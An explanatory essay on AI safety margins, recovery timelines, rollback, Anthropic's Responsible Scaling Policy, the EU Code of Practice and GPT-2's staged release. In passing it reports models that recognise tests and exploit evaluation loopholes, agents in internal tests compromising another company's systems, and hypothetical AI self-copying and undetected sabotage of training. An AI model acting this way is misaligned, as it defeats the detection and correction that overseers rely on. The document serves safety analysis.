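# Safety margins and reversible, staged deployment as protection against catastrophic AI failure

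## What a safety margin is and when a failure can be reversed

A safety margin is the distance between a system's current state and the point at which its failure would be catastrophic. Engineers have long designed bridges and aircraft with margins, and AI companies have adopted the idea. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. Since then developers have also specified capability levels at which they would add protections or stop, and have kept ways to withdraw a model or undo its actions.

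A safety margin lowers the chance that a surprise ends in catastrophe. Reversibility helps after something has gone wrong, but only if people notice the failure and act before the damage becomes permanent.

### The engineering safety factor

Engineers usually express a margin as a safety factor, which is the largest load a structure can carry without failing divided by the load it actually carries. A beam that can hold 30 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of three tonnes, has a safety factor of 3 under a load of 10 kN. If heavier machinery upstairs raises the load to 25 kN, the factor falls to 1.2. The beam is as strong as before and looks much the same from below, but it would now reach its limit if the load rose by another fifth, whereas the original load would have had to triple.

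The same change can also be expressed as a difference, with spare strength falling from 20 kN to 5 kN. Some fields prefer to express margins this way. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that air traffic control keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* discusses a margin measured in time, the rule that drivers should stay at least three seconds behind the car in front.

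Engineers build structures to bear more than the calculated load. Hansson lists five things that this safety factor compensates for: loads higher than anyone foresaw, materials worse than anyone foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Loads and materials vary in ways that engineers can measure, so in principle they could use probabilities instead of a crude multiplier. In practice they have too little data on the extremes. Tests on a material often cannot show which of two probability curves is right when the curves agree in the middle but differ hugely in the tails, where collapses happen.

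The other items on the list are harder to deal with because they are errors in the theory or in its use. Hansson remarks that a calculation can hardly be adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong. Extra strength can protect against mistakes that nobody has identified. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) therefore treat probability analysis and safety factors as complements, and call the factors indispensable for dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Most of the worrying failures of advanced AI are of this kind.

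Sources disagree about how much human error a safety margin covers. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* reports that human error causes by far the larger share of structural failures, and argues that safety factors by their nature do not cover it. Hansson's list of what safety factors cover includes human error. The disagreement is probably about the size of the error. A safety factor of 3 will absorb a small arithmetic mistake, but it won't help if the builder leaves out a beam.

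Safety margins also have drawbacks. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* gives the example of trees. A thick trunk helps a tree survive storms, but a tree that puts its growth into thickness may lose light to taller, thinner neighbors. An AI company that holds back a model while its competitors release theirs is in a similar position.

### Chernobyl: a margin the operators could not see

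Chernobyl's Unit 4 reactor, which exploded on 26 April 1986, had a numerical safety margin with a written limit. This account follows INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group.

Control rods slow a reactor's chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. The operating reactivity margin measured how much of this absorbing capacity was in the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. The lower limit was 15 rods. At 01:06 on 25 April, when the crew began reducing power ahead of a turbine test, the margin was 31 rods. By 07:10 it was 13.2, below the limit. It recovered to 26 late that evening and then fell again. Calculations after the accident put it at 8 rods at 01:22:30 on 26 April, seventy seconds before an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button.

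The computer and instruments that calculated this number were about 50 meters from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to process some 4,000 inputs, so nobody in the control room could read it off a dial. The computer became unreliable during the test, and the IAEA thinks the operator probably did not know the margin in the critical period.

The operators also misunderstood the limit, thinking its purpose was to help them keep power evenly spread through the core. But with so few rods left inside, steam forming in the cooling water sped up the chain reaction much more strongly, so a rise in power could feed on itself. The emergency system was also defective. Its rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and graphite sections attached to them pushed water out of the lower core on the way, which at first strengthened the reaction there. Engineers had found this defect at another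 plant in 1983 and had not fixed it. Nobody knows for certain what began the final surge, but the IAEA judges that inserting the rods probably contributed decisively.

After the accident, Soviet engineers doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods, and control rooms got a numerical display of it. The IAEA also questioned the measure itself, because a crew could satisfy the 15-rod limit with rods in positions where they would do little good in an emergency. Even an accurate reading above the limit did not guarantee that the reactor was far from disaster. Relying on a single test score to judge an AI model has the same problem.

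### Margins in capability, time and possible harm

An AI model has no breaking load, and people who speak of its safety margin may have quite different distances in mind.

A margin in capability is the gap between what a model can do now and the level at which its abilities become dangerous, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers mark such levels with capability thresholds, at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A company may also set a buffer below the threshold so that its tests give warning before a model reaches it. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety policies of this general kind by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the science for governments. The European Union also uses the phrase "safety margin" in its wording on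 AI.

A margin in time is how long people have to act before a danger arrives or becomes permanent. It depends partly on how fast capabilities grow. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021, in a passage that Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, quote, that if very little calendar time separates the first serious warnings from highly capable AI agents, the warnings will have less time to change research and decisions. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as email or a web browser, and x-risk is short for existential risk.)

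A margin in possible harm is the gap between the worst that a system could do where it now operates and a catastrophe. It depends heavily on the system's surroundings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, name three relevant features: how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. So if a company takes a model out of a chatbot and gives it broad access to a data center, the margin in possible harm shrinks even though the margin in capability stays the same. The developer can regain some of that margin by removing permissions, without changing the model.

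Margins in capability and in possible harm have no agreed unit. For the beam, load and capacity are both measured in kilonewtons, so dividing one by the other gives a meaningful ratio. Other dangerous industries use probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

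For AI, Koessler and colleagues compare three things a limit could refer to. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure and forecast, but a very imperfect stand-in for danger. The likelihood and severity of harm are what matter, but estimates of them are still highly unreliable. A model's capabilities fall between the two, both in how easily they can be measured and in how closely they track danger. Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

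We still lack a method for converting test results into probabilities of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking capabilities to them. Bengio and colleagues add that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand well, so even with an agreed threshold it would be difficult to tell when a model had crossed it. A margin in time at least has clear units, such as hours or days, but it needs an endpoint, and nobody can say with confidence how long a given model would take to do irreparable damage.

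### The condition for recovery

A failure does not have to be a catastrophe if people can correct it soon enough. Written out, the condition is:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to correct < time until the harm becomes irrecoverable**

An irrecoverable failure is one after which people can no longer correct the system or restore what was lost. Both sides of the inequality measure time from the start of the failure, which may be well before anyone knows about it.

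- *Detecting* ends when someone, or some automatic monitor, notices that something is wrong.
- *Deciding* includes checking that the alarm is real, finding the people with authority to act, and choosing what to do.
- *Correcting* means stopping the system and removing the cause.

Suppose an AI agent starts corrupting a hospital's records. The staff notice after two hours, take an hour to agree on shutting the agent off, and need three more to find and close every account it uses. If the agent would take 24 hours to overwrite the last clean backup, this six-hour response lets the hospital recover with 18 hours to spare. An agent that works five times as fast would overwrite that backup in under five hours, and the same response would come too late.

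At Chernobyl, inserting the control rods by itself took too long. The rods needed 18 seconds to travel fully into the core, but the instruments registered signs of a ruptured fuel channel nine seconds after the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into similar steps and explains why stopping a system may not be enough. If people contain a hostile AI system and lift the restrictions before eliminating the threat, they face the same threat again. He also separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Planning a response makes sense only for the first kind, because by the time the second occurs, the inequality has already failed.

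A small failure can still be hard to stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades incidents separately by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun.

More capable systems could make each term worse. Detection may take longer because dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also found no clear consensus on the best warning signs, which makes detection harder. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expects in its *Q&A* (2026) that a loss of control would build up gradually and then come suddenly, without the obvious alarms seen in films.

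Decisions may take longer once people depend on a system. Gruetzemacher describes a society so reliant on AI that it cannot collectively bring itself to switch the systems off. Correction may also take longer if a system has left dormant copies of itself on other machines. Meanwhile, a faster system with wider access needs less time to do permanent damage, and Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide how to respond. In the extreme case, there is no time to correct anything. This is the worry behind the "first critical try", the first occasion on which a failure of alignment (an AI system's pursuit of the goals people intended) would be irrecoverable.

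More capable AI can also help the people responding to a failure. AI monitors can read logs faster than any human team, and Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, modeled on the trading halts of stock exchanges, that would cut the time needed to decide on a response to almost nothing. But the monitors must then be reliable themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their oversight, and lists checking whether those systems can be trusted as an open research problem. Gruetzemacher also thinks that hardening power grids and networks against AI attack could make some otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though extremely costly.

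There is little evidence so far on whether the margin in time shrinks as models improve. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on current evidence. The finding that matters for a margin is its other conclusion, that nobody can currently assume protective measures will keep pace with capabilities.

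### Withdrawing a model, undoing its actions, repairing the harm

Companies use several terms for keeping a mistake correctable. Staged release means making a model available in steps, by model size, user group or permitted use, and deciding before each step whether to proceed. Rollback means replacing a deployed model, or a changed system state, with an earlier one. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, before or without public release. A deployment is reversible if the developer can withdraw or restrict it, even if no one can reverse the harm it has done.

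Withdrawing a model stops it from doing more harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually withdraw it quickly. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies, and the *Singapore Consensus* describes the risks of such a release as spreading internationally and irreversibly. When a model is deployed only internally, the developer controls every copy, but the model can still cause harm outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests compromised parts of another company's systems.

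*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's internal state (its context and accumulated information) from the state of the outside world. A developer can always restore the internal state to an earlier point by deleting the later part of the context. The outside world can be restored only in part, and how much depends on what the agent did.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever wants to restore it must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of everything an agent did can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. Restoration can also do damage, for example when someone replaces a file with yesterday's copy and erases the work a colleague did this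 morning.

When an action cannot be undone, the only option left is to repair its effects. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives a mild example in which an agent sends a mistaken notification and then a cancellation. Both messages still exist, but the second may offset the first. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action that can be compensated for later may still cause serious harm in the meantime.

If an agent emails a clinic's patient files to the wrong address, the clinic might cut off the agent's access within a minute, about as fast as anyone could hope, and restore its own mailbox from a backup. It can also warn the patients and pay for any losses they suffer. But if the recipient opened the files after thirty seconds, the patients lost their privacy before the clinic acted, and restoring the mailbox sooner would not have prevented that.

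## Anthropic's capability buffers and the EU's required safety margin

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set a numerical safety margin for capability in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy aimed to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level, measured in effective compute. Anthropic dropped the number thirteen months later because the science of testing could not support it. The European Union has since made a safety margin part of its rules for the most capable models, but lets developers decide how large it should be.

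### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model came close to ASL-3 before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

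A developer can overshoot such a threshold by accident, because a model's abilities grow while it trains and serious tests take a long time, partly because testers may have to give the model extra training first. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and also every three months. It aimed to make the tests strict enough to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the threshold.

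Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that a model would have needed to perform as well if training methods had not improved. If a company finds a training recipe that gives the same performance as the old one would have with three times the computation, effective compute triples. If the company also doubles the actual computation, effective compute is six times what it was. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as how well it predicts text it has not seen.

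The buffer had to be larger than the test interval. Suppose the alarm should sound at 10 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 60. A model tested at 9.9 units, just below the alarm point, isn't due for another test until its effective compute quadruples to 39.6. That is far past the alarm point, but effective compute can still grow by about half before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could continue during testing.

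Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative rate of progress in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain in total. At that rate, the whole sixfold buffer would last just under ten months, and the remainder in the example would last a little over two. If AI sped up its own development so that two years of progress fit into one, the yearly gain would be 81-fold and the buffer would last about five months. These figures are averages across generations of models, and a single large training run can produce the same gain much faster.

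Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the buffer would fail. If a model passed the next level during training, the company would lock down access to its trained parameters and consider deleting them. If a deployed model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review the existing uses. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

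Anthropic also included a margin in time. It promised to promptly fix any weakness it learned of that enabled catastrophic harm from an ASL-3 model, and suggested as a guide doing so within half the time in which such harm could realistically occur. This gives the condition for recovery a safety factor of 2.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, had no sixfold buffer. That day Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, which it keeps in a public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). In it, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish a sixfold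 buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

The missing buffer matters much more than the three days, because it shows how much a company would have to know to keep such a promise. To be sure that a test gives a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level, testers need to know how scores rise with effective compute and where the danger begins. Engineers can load sample beams until they break, but nobody can find a bioweapons threshold that way. In its changelog, Anthropic calls a precise buffer an aspirational goal and concludes that the science of evaluation is too immature to set one.

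Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full round of tests when a model showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on tests in risky fields, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. The company counted these improvements in months because it had no measure of their effect.

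Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to argue in writing that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. It would also informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. The policy therefore kept a margin but left its size to the company's judgment.

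### How much a model gains between tests

A fixed interval in months gives less protection as progress speeds up. If a measure doubles every *d* months, then in *t* months it grows by a factor of

**2^(t/d)**

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, publishes the best-known figures for *d*. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

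| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 1.8 times between tests six months apart. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about 3.2 times. To keep growth between tests at 1.8 times, a developer would now have to test every three months, the interval Anthropic gave up in 2024 as too hurried. Version 2.2 also allowed about a month for the tests and the decision, which extends the six months to seven, and in seven months at the current pace the time horizon grows about 3.8 times.

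These figures describe only software skill and should not stand in for other abilities. Software skill is a poor guide, for example, to how well a model could help someone make a pathogen. If a time horizon grows 3.2 times, say from 10 hours to 32, it does not follow that effective compute has grown 3.2 times or that the model is 3.2 times as dangerous. Harm can stay near zero through several doublings of the time horizon, then jump when a model masters the last step that was holding an attacker back. The formula can still show whether a testing schedule has kept up with the pace of change.

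One of Anthropic's markers shows roughly how quickly a margin can disappear. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. In March 2025 the longest time horizon that METR measured was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The comparison is loose, since completing half of METR's tasks is not the same as handling a wide range of work. Even so, the marker was comfortably ahead of the models when Anthropic chose it, and within two years it was no longer useful as a warning.

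The threshold behind that marker also became harder to judge. Version 2.2 defined it as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

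### How a model can improve after its test

So far the growth has come from newer models, but people can also learn to get more out of a model after its training is finished. They can prompt it to work through a problem in steps, or have it write twenty answers and keep the best. They can connect it to a browser and a programming environment, or build scaffolding, which is software that splits a long job into parts and feeds the results back. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on selected examples, can add specialized skills or stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

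Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared these gains by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. For most of the techniques they surveyed, the estimate was more than 5 times as much, and for some it was more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

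A fivefold gain would take up most of a sixfold buffer. In the earlier example, a new technique that improved a model at 39.6 units fivefold would make it perform like a model at 198, more than three times the danger point. This calculation is pessimistic, because a technique that helps with mathematics may do little for laboratory work, and combined techniques usually give less than the product of their separate gains. Anthropic also meant to test its models with close to the best techniques it knew, so only later discoveries would use up the buffer. But its own review found that some of its tests lacked techniques that were already standard.

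In 2023 Anthropic tried to account for this in the threshold. A model counted as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous capability after improvements costing less than 1% of what its training had cost. Anthropic dropped both that figure and the buffer in version 2.0. Under version 2.2, testers were instead to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have, and to leave headroom in case someone stole the model and improved it in the following months. Anthropic conceded that estimating these future effects was very difficult.

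Capability gains after a test complicate staged deployment because they also affect models already in use. A developer decides whether to release a model using the evidence available at the time. If someone publishes a better scaffold a month later, the safety margin shrinks, but there is no new release to prompt another decision. This is why Anthropic applied its six-month rule to existing models as well as new ones.

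### Claude Opus 4: when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. It would then apply the next set of safeguards and check that the model did not need even stronger ones. Anthropic expected a substantial period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

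That happened in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had this ability, though it had not established that it did, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers (separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs) and stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters.

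The rule makes uncertainty a reason to add protection, so a developer with poor tests has to act sooner than one with good tests. This partly makes up for the missing buffer, and the company does not have to locate the threshold exactly. In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the list of threats, while the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic's reason was that a technique for tricking the model would give dangerous help to many more people than a theft would.

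A precautionary rule of this kind works only if the next set of safeguards is ready. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready, and Anthropic later judged their cost reasonable. If they had not been, version 2.2 called for quick temporary measures. If those were inadequate, the company's own rule already required a rollback, in which it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. Anthropic had not yet worked out the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4.

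### Version 3.0 and its critics

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, abandoned the idea that reaching a given capability level would automatically trigger a fixed set of safeguards. It lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For the highest thresholds, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

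Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. It had expected clear thresholds but found what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. By the growth formula, at METR's current pace, a study that takes a year describes models with a tenth of the time horizon of the newest ones.

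Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and an uncertain test result was weak evidence for regulation. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

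The underlying problem is collective action. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund were most worried by the loss of the commitment to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company would have faced public scrutiny for breaking such a promise, and would have sent a much stronger signal by keeping it than any report could. They also note that protection against theft by states has moved from a future requirement to a recommendation for the industry, and that other companies may use the change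 as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Williams and Freund grew more favorable after closer study. Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. The old commitment was never absolute, because a footnote in the second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old scheme also gave the company a reason not to find that a threshold had been crossed, since that finding would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

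Their point about incentives counts against any buffer that a developer polices by itself, because the people who measure a model's capabilities work for the company that has to stop if the result is too high. Version 3.0 eases that pressure by making the consequences of admitting a high result less severe. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. But Williams and Freund point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

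Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has neither a numerical buffer nor a test interval measured in effective compute. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment if it has a clear lead in building a model able to automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. It can also pause at other times.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times, and admits that it has been difficult to pin down. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, it is reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled or is expected to double, plausibly in part because of AI. An observed doubling would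 also be a late signal, because any remaining margin would already be shrinking twice as fast.

One threshold in version 3.4 directly concerns irrecoverable failure. It covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, for instance by manipulating how a company trains its next models. Anthropic says that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that goes unnoticed. In the recovery inequality, detection would take so long that no correction, however fast, could make up for it.

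### The EU's safety margin and its duty to withdraw

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, completed in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. Measure 4.1 asks these developers to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

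The margin must be appropriate to the risk, and must take account of the limits, changes and uncertainties in three things:

- *The sources of risk.* A model may become more capable after its assessment.
- *The assessment.* Testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- *The safeguards.* Someone may get around them or switch them off, or the model may subvert them.

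The EU's required margin covers more than Anthropic's buffer did. The factor of six allowed for growth in capability during training and, less directly, for weak tests. It did not allow for safeguards failing, because it measured only the distance to the point where a developer would need them. The EU's mention of past accuracy is also useful, because a developer whose tests have repeatedly understated its models' capabilities would have to leave more room next time, as an engineer would with a supplier whose steel had often been below strength.

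The Code has no equivalent of the factor of six, so each developer chooses and defends its own margin. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must describe its margin in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office can therefore compare margins across companies and check forecasts against what later happened. But a developer that picks a thin margin has broken no explicit limit, and the AI Office would have to argue that the margin was not "appropriate".

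Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a developer may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon won't be, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Because the rule also covers risks that will soon become unacceptable, it obliges a developer to act while some margin remains. The Code also lists staged access as an example of a safeguard, such as starting with vetted users and widening access as evidence comes in.

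The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the law behind it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

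The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff a few days before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

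The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

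*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices in response, and about reports that new models are getting technically harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the EU to go beyond information requests and use its full powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare, since the strictest duties rest on the companies' own statements. With so few evaluators, the Commission will probably depend on those statements for some time. The duty to recall a model is in force, but it is still unclear how quickly the EU could force a recall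 that a developer opposed.

### Sizing a margin when nobody knows where the threshold is

AI developers have plenty of test scores but do not know where the safety limit lies, whereas Chernobyl's operators had a limit of 15 rods but could not see how close they were to it.

A developer can still do part of the calculation without knowing the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. Suppose it expects the ability to grow by a factor of 3.2 before the next tests, and thinks its current tests miss enough for the true level to be 1.5 times the measured one. Multiplying these gives 4.8, so the alarm should sound when the measured ability is a little over a fifth of the dangerous level. The developer needs to know the dangerous level to turn that fraction into a specific test result.

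Suppose experts place the danger threshold anywhere from 3 to 30 times the model's measured ability. The model could reach 4.8 times its measured ability before anyone tests it again, so it is already too close if the lowest estimate is right. If the highest is right, it could grow another sixfold beyond that and still be below the threshold. Better testing might cut the allowance for hidden ability from 1.5 to 1.25, but that would lower the 4.8 only to 4, which is still between the two estimates. The disagreement about the threshold is much larger than any error the developer can correct by testing more carefully.

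Structural engineers who are unsure of a material's strength design for the weakest batch they might plausibly get. An AI developer could likewise measure its margin from the lowest credible threshold. This gives a definite answer if that threshold is well above what current models can do. It also gives critics a specific claim to dispute, that no lower threshold is credible. The threshold may change, though, because better defenses against a pathogen would raise the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and a newly published laboratory method could lower it.

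The leading models may already have passed the lowest credible threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from its models is low, and in practice it treats them as having crossed the threshold. Once a model has crossed it, no capability buffer remains. Safety then depends on the safeguards and on how fast the company can respond when they fail, so the most important part of the EU's margin is the allowance for people getting around safeguards.

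## GPT-2 and open-weight models: staged releases that cannot be withdrawn

OpenAI published the model's trained parameters, or weights, at every stage of GPT-2's release in 2019. It could hold back the next, larger version but could not recall the ones already out. Developers of open-weight models are in the same position today with far more capable systems.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which generated coherent paragraphs of text, in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. Larger versions generally wrote better, so the company used size as a rough proxy for danger. It published the smallest version in February 2019, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November.

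*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the staged release. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and flood social media with abuse. It wanted time to study the smaller versions before deciding whether to release the larger ones, and it hoped the public would use the delay to become a little more suspicious of what it read.

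Between stages, OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse, worked on software to detect GPT-2's writing, and arranged for four outside institutions to study the model. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and asked people whether the results were credible. People found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the step from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million, which gave some reassurance about publishing the largest version.

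Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that its output quickly came to reflect each ideology. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could do the same, so the danger of releasing a version depended partly on what others would later train it to do.

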